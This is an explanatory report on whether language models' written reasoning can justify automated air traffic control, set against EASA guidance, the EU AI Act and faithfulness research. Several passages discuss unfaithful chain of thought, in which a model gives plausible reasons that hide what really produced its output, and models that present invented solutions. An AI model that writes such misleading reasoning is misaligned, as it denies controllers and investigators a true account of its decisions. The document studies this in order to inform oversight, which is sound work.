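# Whether AI systems' stated reasoning can justify automated safety-critical decisions

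## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is an AI system that produces text. Software can turn some of that text into actions, such as a database query, an edit to a file or an instruction to an aircraft. The model can also write reasons for an output, either before or after producing it. These written reasons are its stated reasoning. Some engineers hope that stated reasoning will make it acceptable to automate safety-critical decisions, which are decisions where an error can directly cause death, injury or major damage.

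Air traffic control is the leading example because two researchers expressed the hope in a paper. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) connected language models to an air traffic simulator at Delft University of Technology and had them keep aircraft apart without human help. The best version succeeded in nearly every case. They write in the abstract that language models can explain their decisions, and that explaining decisions had been "a significant roadblock" to automatic air traffic control.

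That sentence contains two claims. The first is that automation stalled for want of explanations. Andriuškevičius and Sun cite nothing for it, although their introduction mentions earlier European projects, TAPAS and ARTIMATION, that aimed to make an AI system's decisions intelligible to controllers. Those projects show that people in the field thought explanations worth working on, but not that explanations were the main thing missing, rather than, say, a low enough error rate. The second claim is that language models now supply the missing explanations. Whether they do depends on what a model's text about its own decision actually is.

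Most research in the area is more cautious than the Delft work, in which the agent issues commands itself. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), researchers have mostly used language models in air traffic control as interfaces, high-level reasoners or sources of knowledge. In some designs, a conventional solver finds the safe solutions and the model can only filter or rank them.

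### What a controller does

The purposes of air traffic control are to prevent collisions and expedite traffic, according to Annex 11 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation (quoted in a working paper by IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations). Controllers prevent collisions by keeping aircraft at least a set distance apart, which is far more than two aircraft need to miss each other.

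A conflict is a predicted situation in which two aircraft will come closer than that minimum. *Conflict Detection*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes how controllers look for conflicts en route, the phase of flight between departure and arrival. They first scan for aircraft at the same level, then discard the pairs that clearly won't meet, then work out the minimum distance for the remaining pairs. Climbing and descending aircraft take more checks, since each may cross several occupied levels. Finding a conflict is harder than resolving it. To resolve one, the controller instructs a change of level, heading or speed and then monitors whether the aircraft comply. The difficulty of detection affects the value of explanations, because a system that misses a conflict issues no instruction to explain.

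The usual en-route minima are 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, with many exceptions. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation* of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for controllers requires 5 miles below flight level 600 (flight levels give altitude in hundreds of feet, so about 60,000 feet) and 10 miles at or above it. It allows 3 miles up to flight level 230 where radar coverage and displays meet certain conditions. A standard formation of aircraft needs an extra mile, and a small aircraft flying close behind one of the largest jets may need as many as 8 miles because of wake turbulence. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires 1,000 feet of vertical separation up to flight level 410 and 2,000 feet above that, with larger figures for some supersonic and military flights. From flight level 290 upward, it also requires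 2,000 feet around any aircraft not approved for the reduced 1,000-foot spacing.

A loss of separation occurs when aircraft actually come closer than the minimum. SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation* (2025) notes that this normally means breaching both the horizontal and vertical minima at once. Two aircraft 1 mile apart horizontally and 1,000 feet apart vertically are still separated. DFS's *infringements of separation*, a page from Germany's air navigation service, explains that the minima include a buffer, so an infringement is not necessarily dangerous. The buffer can disappear quickly, though, because two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close 5 miles in about 19 seconds.

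Controllers already have software that calculates conflicts from positions, tracks and flight plans. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* lists several such tools, including a short-term alert that looks one or two minutes ahead and a tactical tool that looks up to five to eight minutes ahead. Their geometric calculations are quite different from how a language model works.

### How a language model issues an instruction

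A language model takes some text and calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model writes everything this way, including a command to an aircraft and the reasons for that command. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a word other than the most likely one, so the same situation can produce different instructions on different runs.

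The loop alone produces only text. To act, the model needs tools, which are functions that other software runs at the model's request. *How tool use works*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that the model emits a structured request, code outside the model carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

Andriuškevičius and Sun's agent has tools to list all aircraft, return the details of each conflict, watch the traffic for a set time and send commands to the simulator. In a three-aircraft example from the paper, the agent requests the aircraft data, requests the conflict data for each pair, and turns aircraft AB112 to a heading of 225 degrees. It requests the data again, finds a remaining conflict, and sends AB426 down 2,000 feet. It then checks once more and stops. It can summarize the situation and give the reasons for its strategy only at the end, after the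 simulated aircraft have received their commands.

### Reasoning before, after and in summary

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer or action. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras to get 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so the written 13 can help to produce the 30, but it need not. The model may already favour an answer before it writes anything, and the steps may then merely lead up to it.

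An after-the-fact explanation, such as the closing summary in the Delft system, is a set of reasons that a model gives once the answer or action is fixed. It cannot have helped to cause the command, because the command came first. It may still be accurate, as a person's account of last week's decision may be, but the model would need some source of information about how it made the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) repeats an argument for doubting that models have one: the model generates the explanation by the same process as the decision, and has no separate information about how that process went.

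When an agent issues several commands, the same passage can be both an after-the-fact explanation and a chain of thought. Suppose an agent commands AB112 to turn, writes a paragraph giving reasons for both that turn and a descent for AB426, and then commands the descent. The paragraph is an after-the-fact explanation of the turn and a chain of thought for the descent.

The reasoning a user sees on the screen may be only a summary of the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation states that customers never receive the raw chain of thought. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models they must request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request. For OpenAI's open-weight models, however, which anyone can download and run, the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*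 advises hosting services to return the raw text by default. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an engineer who reads one still has to determine whether it matches the chain of thought and whether the chain of thought matches what produced the output.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

Researchers call that second match faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. Neither is the same as the decision being right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

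An invented case shows how the three can differ. Two airliners, Heron 21 and Plover 6, are cruising at flight level 350 toward the same crossing point. Heron 21 is 80 nautical miles away at 480 knots and will get there in ten minutes. Plover 6 is 72 miles away at 420 knots, so in ten minutes it will be 2 miles short of the point, which puts the two aircraft in conflict. A language model issues the instruction "Heron 21, descend to flight level 340" and adds that the two aircraft would otherwise pass within about two miles of each other, and that 1,000 feet will keep them apart.

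If flight level 340 is free and both aircraft have approval for the reduced spacing, the instruction is correct. The explanation is also plausible, and a controller could check it in a few seconds. But suppose the aircraft at the top of the list descended in every example in the model's prompt, and the model simply followed that pattern. It would have told Heron 21 to descend even if Plover 6 had been 40 miles further back. The explanation is then unfaithful, even though everything in it is true of the traffic, because the distance between the aircraft did not affect the output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct without being faithful, if the model reached the same conclusion another way.

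Some of the cases include a third aircraft, Teal 40, to show each property occurring alone. Teal 40 is at flight level 340 and is due over the crossing point at the same time as Heron 21. In these cases, the descent removes one conflict and creates another.

| Traffic at flight level 340 | Reason given for the descent | What produced the instruction | Correct | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
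| None | A storm ahead, on a day with clear skies | The converging tracks | Yes | No | No |
| Teal 40 | The conflict with Plover 6 | Heron 21's place on the list | No | Yes | No |
| Teal 40 | Heron 21 is first on the list | Heron 21's place on the list | No | No | Yes |
| None | The conflict with Plover 6 | Heron 21's place on the list | Yes | Yes | No |

An engineer would most like to have the explanation that sounds worst, "first on the list", because it exposes the fault at once, while the convincing explanation of the wrong descent hides it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes the explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. How convincing an explanation is also depends on who reads it. A controller who has just looked at flight level 340 will reject the descent,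 while one who checks only the two aircraft in the explanation may approve it. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about doctors and lay readers.

A reader cannot tell from an explanation's text whether it is faithful. The honest version of the Heron 21 explanation and the version that conceals the list pattern are word for word identical. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in measuring faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. The alternatives are all indirect. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that there is no known true explanation to compare against, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the substitute measures rest on different assumptions and may disagree.

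Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it will always fail a strict test on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want a standard for "sufficiently faithful", which an explanation might meet for one task or range of inputs but not for another. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the output, but not to include every internal calculation. They divide this requirement into four conditions.

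### Reliable enough for what

How faithful an explanation must be depends on its use. A controller who must accept or reject an instruction within seconds needs help telling good instructions from bad ones, and even a quite unfaithful explanation could provide it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though they contain no information about how the system works, because the explanations look better when the answers are better. Language models can't be relied on to have this property, since a model may write equally well in support of a bad instruction.

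Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanation as an argument for a human to assess, whether or not it reflects the model's inner workings. On that view, the Heron 21 explanation is useful because the controller can check the two-mile figure. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal. A reader can probably act safely on an unfaithful explanation if they can check everything that matters, including whether Teal 40 is there, but not otherwise.

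An accident investigator or an engineer looking for a fault needs the system's stated reasoning to be faithful. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but misclassifies them as a static sign, while its chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed that chain of thought would repair the wrong thing.

The most demanding use of an explanation, and the one the roadblock claim concerns, is to justify letting the system issue instructions that no controller checks. For this, an explanation of one descent instruction has to support predictions about how the system will handle future traffic. If the geometry produced the instruction, there is some reason to expect a sensible one when the geometry changes, but there is no such reason if the list order produced it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not establish whether the method it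 describes is safe. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic about such explanations, accept that they are not enough for fully autonomous, high-stakes use without stronger guarantees of reliability and monitoring.

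## Regulations and guidance on what an explanation has to do

If a lack of explanations is holding back automatic air traffic control, the rules for such systems should require them. In Europe those rules come largely from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft. EASA has written a lot about explanations, but almost all of it is guidance or still in draft.

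Binding EU law on air traffic control requires very little of explanations. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024), EASA looked for existing rules that could support requirements on how people work with AI. For large aeroplanes, it found a rule that requires manufacturers to design the flight deck so that crews make fewer errors and can manage the ones they do make. It found no such rule for air traffic control. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the main law in that area, requires a provider to assess the safety of any change to its equipment, procedures or people, but does not require equipment design to take human factors into account. A provider installing a language model would have had to argue that the change was safe, but no rule on equipment design required that argument to address explanations.

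Guidance can still bind individual companies. EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 (2023) that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements EASA writes for a particular product to fill a gap in the general rules.

The Concept Paper consists mostly of numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. For many of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", its current idea of how an applicant could show it has met the objective.

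### The AI levels

EASA demands more as people hand more authority to the system. The table summarizes what EASA expects the end user to need at each level.

| Level | Who does what | One of EASA's examples | Explanation the end user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system sharpens what a person perceives | A conflict probe that checks the levels an aircraft will climb through | Nothing beyond what existing systems give |
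| 1B | The system helps a person decide | A suggested diversion or route | Enough to use the output in a decision |
| 2A | The system does allotted tasks to help a person reach their goal | Conflict detection and resolution | Enough to cooperate, including feedback on what the system did |
| 2B | Person and system share a goal and can reallocate tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot for a lone pilot | Enough to collaborate, negotiate or argue |
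| 3A | The system works independently and a person can override it when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | The system works with no end user | Fully autonomous control of a sector | None |

EASA also has a Level 0 for systems that collect or analyse information but have no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. EASA (2026) described this level in a September paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

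The Delft agent would fit at Level 2A if a controller watched it and could override it at any moment. But the roadblock claim concerns a system that issues instructions nobody checks. EASA puts fully autonomous control of a sector, the block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles, at Level 3B. It requires more explanation during operation as automation increases up to Level 3A, but requires none at Level 3B because nobody is there to read it. In this scheme, explanations help a person share or supervise the work, so permission for the system to work alone has to rest on other evidence.

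That permission may be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or Level 3A system before 2035, and expects to approve Level 3B systems only in 2050.

### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability gives end users understandable information on how a system came to its results. "Development & post-ops" explainability gives engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators the deeper view of the design that they need. EASA expects to require the second kind at every level from 1 to 3, including 3B, with the depth depending mainly on how much harm a failure could do.

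Even EASA treats explanations as secondary. Its main instrument is learning assurance, which is evidence that the developers chose suitable data, trained the model properly and tested it on cases it had not seen. EASA calls this a prerequisite for confidence in a system's performance, and writes that without such confidence "AI explainability is impractical". The hope behind the Delft work is the reverse, that explanations will supply the confidence. EASA does admit that learning assurance may leave the inside of a complex model such as a neural network too opaque, and it wants explanations to help with that.

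The first two objectives require the applicant to list the people other than end users who need explanations, and to work out what each group needs them for. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to find residual bias, and support the case that the system has no unintended behaviours. The tendency to send down the first aircraft on the list, in the invented Heron 21 case, is the kind of unintended behaviour that an engineer would want an explanation to reveal.

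The applicant should then identify and document the methods that will meet those needs (Objective EXP-03). EASA distinguishes explanations of the model as a whole from explanations of a single output. Its examples for a single output include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the result, and local approximation, which fits a simpler model to the system's behaviour around one case. One example for the model as a whole is finding the inputs that most strongly activate a given part of the network. All these examples come from computer vision, and none is an explanation that the system writes about itself. An applicant with a language model would therefore have to propose and defend a method with little help from the guidance.

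The next objectives concern when to trust the output at all:

- EXP-04 requires the system to indicate how confident it is in an output, based on actual measurements or a quantified uncertainty.
- EXP-05 requires it to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which its performance holds.
- EXP-06 requires it to monitor whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits.
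- EXP-07 requires it to monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level.

A language model can write "I am 95% sure that this descent is safe" whether or not that figure is accurate, so the sentence alone wouldn't meet EXP-04. The applicant would need measurements showing, for instance, that about 95% of the instructions given with that level of confidence turned out to be safe.

Under EXP-08 the applicant must record the results of this monitoring, and under EXP-09 the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after the event, with a way to retrieve them. EASA intends the data for the organisation that operates the system, to monitor its own safety; for the applicant, to watch for drift away from expected behaviour; and for accident investigators, to reconstruct what happened. The recording should start automatically, run for as long as the system does, and let an investigator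 rebuild the sequence of inputs and outputs. It may have to include the end user's conversations with other people, or images of the user's actions at the workstation. If the system is on board an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash.

The investigator therefore works from a log of the system's inputs and outputs. A language model's stated reasoning would be logged as another output, which investigators could compare with the rest. EASA nowhere suggests that the system's own account could replace the log. The log has limits too. The Heron 21 log would contain the aircraft list and the descent instruction, but an investigator would still have to work out that the order of the list had produced the instruction.

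### The five attributes of an operational explanation

EASA sets out five attributes that would let companies design for explainability to end users and let authorities assess it: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Before addressing these attributes, the applicant has to determine how much explanation each task-relevant output needs (EXP-10).

Understandability is the easiest requirement for a language model to meet. EXP-11 requires explanations in a clear and unambiguous form that the end user can perceive correctly, understand in the context of the task and act on. Fluent text in a controller's own vocabulary has an obvious advantage here over a saliency map.

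Relevance has a stricter meaning than the word suggests. Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person who receives it can use it to assess whether the decision was appropriate. EASA lists what it might contain:

- the goal of the action;
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training;
- the usual way of reasoning, either as the logic of the inference or as the steps and the weight given to each factor;
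- the elements of the situation that the system selected and analysed;
- any trade-off between, say, operational needs, cost and risk;
- the sources of the data.

The Heron 21 explanation gives a goal (to keep two aircraft apart) and one element of the situation (the two-mile gap). It omits where the positions came from and which other aircraft the model took into account. A controller couldn't tell from the text whether those included Teal 40 at flight level 340, so the explanation would be a poor basis for assessing the descent.

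EXP-13 requires the applicant to set the level of abstraction, meaning the amount of detail, according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. EXP-14 lets users adjust it where the system allows customisation. EASA describes a trade-off, since a long explanation demands attention and a terse one may leave the user puzzled. Its treatment of trust is less convincing. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while users with low trust may ask for more detail. That probably describes what people want, but as a design rule it would give the least material for catching a bad instruction to the controller who trusts the system most and is most likely to accept one.

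For timeliness, EXP-15 requires the applicant to define when explanations are given, considering how urgent the situation is, and EXP-16 requires the system to give an explanation, or more detail, on request. Before the operation, training users in how the system works lets them interpret its behaviour later without any message from it, which EASA calls latent explainability. During operation, information should come before an action that affects the conduct of the operation. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the aircraft's undercarriage, because the aircraft will handle differently. EASA also accepts explanations afterwards, including in time-critical situations, where it sees no benefit to the user in a real-time explanation.

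EASA recommends that the more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action. This can be hard to apply in air traffic control, where an instruction to resolve a conflict is short-term and tactical but may also be urgent. A controller has time to read a sentence or two if Heron 21 is ten minutes from the crossing point, but if it is one minute away, EASA's reasoning implies that there is no point in offering an explanation. Even when there is plenty of time, the Delft agent gives a closing summary, which is the kind of explanation suited to urgent cases.

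Validity is the last attribute, and the one that matters most for stated reasoning. EXP-17 states only that, for each output relevant to the task, "the applicant should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA explains at length how clear, detailed and prompt an explanation should be, but it does not define validity or say how to establish that an explanation is true. Validity is also the only one of the five attributes for which EASA gives no means of compliance.

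Two further objectives deal with the system's limits. Training must include procedures for when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its declared range (EXP-18), and users must be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19). A warning such as "this traffic pattern is outside the range the system was tested on" may do more for safety than any explanation of why the system chose a descent.

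### Explanation and trust

EASA wants explanations for end users mainly because it expects users to lose track of the logic behind automatic decisions as systems take on more authority. It fears that this would make users' interaction with the systems less efficient and weaken their trust. But EASA also describes explainability, in a note, as only one of several contributors to trust. Others include the user's experience with the system and whether it went well, the system's maturity, the predictability of its decisions, and the assurance processes behind its reliability.

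EASA also points out that some explanations should reduce trust, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning. Engineers often talk as if the purpose of explanations were simply to increase trust, but by that standard the best explanation would be the most persuasive one, however bad the decision. By 2026 EASA was listing both over-trust and under-trust as problems, and warning that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

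The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots at EU level, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers and objects to rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority, so transparency alone would not satisfy it. The association adds that AI systems may present invented solutions without telling the user they are invented. A fluent explanation could make this harder to notice.

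### From guidance to rules, and where language models fit

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. The draft contains "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness and responds to the EU AI Act. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation site, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and makes operational explainability part of a specification on human-centred design. The article's example is an air traffic control assistant that suggests how to resolve conflicts and would have to explain its suggestions clearly and let controllers override them instantly.

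The same article shows that much of the draft does not concern explanations. The applicant must classify each hazard on a scale from fatalities to no impact, and estimate its likelihood per hour of operation. The most demanding category, "extremely improbable", means less than once in a billion hours. These ratings determine the assurance level, which sets how much evidence the applicant needs. Explanations of individual instructions, even a thousand good ones, cannot supply these likelihood estimates.

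Language models are mostly outside this first draft. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA representative Waller, gives language models as an example of hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with logic- or knowledge-based methods. 120magl reports that the draft also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. A language model that keeps aircraft apart therefore has no route to approval in the 2025 draft, whether it is classed as generative or hybrid.

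Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, large language models and Level 3 automation, including operations where the human end user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, describes the approach to language models as cautious. Applicants could use off-the-shelf models, including language models, only under strict limits on how critical the function is and after careful evaluation of their performance. These conditions restrict what the model may do and measure how well it does it, but neither gives credit for the model's ability to describe its reasons.

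Other parts of Issue 03 follow the same logic. According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to limit the uncertainty by declaring the conditions in which the system may operate. An applicant could lower the required assurance level by one by showing that the system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. For Level 3, EASA describes oversight either by a remote person, who may step in when the system alerts them, or by an independent "operational oversight system" that monitors the AI in place of a human. Because that oversight system is a machine, it can supervise the AI without reasons in plain English.

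All of this is unfinished. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of 10 September 2026, the rulemaking system listed NPA 2025-07 as awaiting responses to comments, and a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, was still to come. EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie that work to the areas of aviation law that the AI Act amends. In early December, EASA's consultation page still offered only the proposed version of Issue 03.

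Industry standards are no further ahead. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing software standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. The standard that should address these shortcomings, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026, according to slides from an ELISA workshop on open-source software in safety applications, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026).

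Companies already sell traceable reasoning as a feature. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA ran in September, is a cockpit system that helps crews organize information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan reports that its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the software should make its reasoning traceable to the crew. The company also says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". FOR-DEC AI is a Level 1 product, and EASA regards explanations at that level as support for a human decision.

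### Verified outputs and tool qualification

A principle in EASA's September 2026 paper shows more clearly than any of the explainability objectives that full, independent verification of a model's outputs could substitute for understanding the model. The principle covers AI-based tools that approved organisations use, for example to help engineers with certification work. In aviation, qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its job. EASA says that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

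EASA is extending to AI the principle that a good enough check on the product makes the producer less important. Aviation software engineers have long followed this principle. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification when it replaces a step in the process and nobody verifies its output.

"Fully" means that the check has to cover everything that could make the output unsafe, so confirming the distance between Heron 21 and Plover 6, for example, would not be enough. "Independently" rules out using the model's own account as the check, however good its reasons look, because the account comes from the same source as the output. A developer could not easily get round this by using a second AI system as the checker, because, according to 120magl, the NPA excludes AI verification tools unless there are independent human checks.

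EASA wrote the principle for tools inside organisations, and has not said that an air traffic control agent could avoid scrutiny in the same way. An instruction to an aircraft has to go out within seconds or minutes, so a person or program would have to check it that quickly. A separate program could recalculate the separation of every aircraft from the radar data, but whether that amounts to full verification depends on what the program checks. Still, the principle suggests what a regulator might accept in place of insight into the model, and EASA does not mention explanations in it.

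The rest of the paper has a similar balance. EASA lists explainability among the kinds of evidence that authorities should consider, but explanations come up once in its questions for applicants, under the human role, alongside alerts, override and training. The safety questions are about validation in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, and three of its articles deal with understanding what a system did. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must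 be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Very little of this applies directly to aviation. The Act's list of uses that are high-risk in themselves includes road traffic but not air traffic, and Article 2 exempts products under the EU's basic aviation regulation from nearly all of the Act's own duties. Article 108 instead amends the aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take into account the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it adopts future rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, including rules for airworthiness, air traffic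 management and drones. Articles 13 and 14 are in that section, so they will influence the rules that come out of EASA's work, although "take into account" leaves EASA considerable freedom over how.

Article 86 of the Act gives people such as job applicants a right to an explanation, but it doesn't entitle a passenger on Heron 21 to an explanation of the descent. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself* that the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation similarly uphold an individual's right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. These rights help people challenge a decision after it has been made. They are little use against a loss of separation, where the harm may come within minutes and the person supervising the system, rather than the passenger, needs the explanation.

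Most of the Act's provisions on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, according to a Council of the EU document. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. New rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), an article from the European research project THEMIS 5.0. These dates matter less for air traffic control than EASA's second proposal, because the Act's requirements can apply to controllers' equipment only through aviation rules.

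### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a non-binding plan, has no counterpart to EASA's objectives on explanations. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and proposes gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. It also warns against personifying AI and wants engineers to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. This warning is relevant to stated reasoning because reasons written in the first person encourage readers to treat the model as a colleague. EASA shares this concern and uses the term "situation representation" to avoid attributing awareness to a system.

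The UK Civil Aviation Authority builds on five principles that the British government set out for all regulators in 2023, one of which is appropriate transparency and explainability. The government defined explainability as the extent to which the relevant people can access, interpret and understand a system's decision-making processes. Regulators are meant to apply this principle in their own fields, but it includes no method for testing an explanation.

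American medical law is more specific than any of the aviation documents about what an explanation has to do. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that developers describe the software's inputs, the logic of its algorithm in plain language, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The FDA also excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, reasoning that clinicians under time pressure are more prone to automation bias and have too little time to consider other information. It revised the guidance in January 2026, but only Congress can change the condition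 itself, which is in the statute.

Here an explanation does lead to lighter regulatory oversight, but only because a qualified person will use it to reach their own judgement. Software that fails this condition is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, and its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. If aviation had the same rule, an agent that sent commands to aircraft by itself would fail the condition, and so would an advisory system that gave a controller thirty seconds to agree.

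The Trump administration has proposed removing a disclosure requirement from a separate set of American rules on health software, according to DHInsights' *Trump admin moves to roll back AI transparency rules* (2026). The requirement makes developers disclose how they built and tested their AI tools, in documents known as model cards. A clinician who wants to review the basis of a recommendation may find those test results more useful than the reasons a model writes for one patient.

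### Whether any of them requires faithfulness

None of these documents uses "faithful" in Jacovi and Goldberg's technical sense or sets a test for faithfulness, but several come close. EASA defines operational explainability as information on how the system "came to its results", and the British definition refers to the system's decision-making processes. Read literally, both definitions exclude the unfaithful version of the Heron 21 explanation. EASA also suggests that an explanation might include the weight given to each factor, which makes sense only if those are the weights the system actually used.

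The practical criteria are weaker. An explanation meets EXP-12 if the user can assess the decision with it, and it meets the American condition if the clinician can review the basis of the recommendation. An unfaithful explanation could meet either criterion if the reader can fully check it. Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires that users be able to interpret an output and use it appropriately, could be met in a similar way. A developer could satisfy much of what these provisions require with text that is merely plausible, if the assessor judged it by how well readers understood it.

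What an applicant has to show then depends on what EASA means by validity in EXP-17. It might mean that the explanation is true of the world, in which case the two-mile figure passes, or that it correctly describes how the system reached its decision, which an applicant would need experiments to show. For Heron 21, the engineers could reverse the order of the aircraft list without changing the traffic and see whether the model now told Plover 6 to descend. They could also move Plover 6 back 40 miles and see whether the instruction to Heron 21 disappeared. Issue 02 neither requires nor describes such a test.

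## Conceptual arguments about what a stated reason can justify

EASA requires explanations to be valid but does not define validity, and the right definition depends on what an explanation is for. An explanation can serve as evidence that a particular decision is right, evidence that the system is sound in general, help for a person who must accept or reject a decision in time, or a record for investigators. Only some of these uses require the explanation to be faithful to the system's actual reasoning. For the others, it is enough that the reader can check the explanation's content.

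### Four jobs for an explanation

A checkable explanation can show that a decision is right, regardless of how the system reached it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of an AI system that judges whether a maze has a way through. If the system only answers "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the user can quickly trace it, and a valid path proves the answer. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to judging a single recommendation. They compare the path to a certificate in computer science, extra information that lets someone quickly confirm the answer to a hard problem.

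A certificate may be able to prove only one of the possible answers. Fok and Weld point out that a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Air traffic control has a similar difficulty, because "this descent is safe" is a claim about every aircraft nearby, and the invented Heron 21 explanation covers only Plover 6. A full certificate would list how close Heron 21 will come to each aircraft that could get in its way. Ordinary software could confirm this list, and the list would not need to contain any reasons.

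A controller who must accept or reject an instruction also needs a stated reason that can be checked more quickly than working out the answer afresh. A list of forty distances would be good evidence for a program that can check them all, but a controller with only a minute to decide could make little use of it. A controller who can check the descent itself doesn't need to rely on the stated reason reflecting how the system reached its answer.

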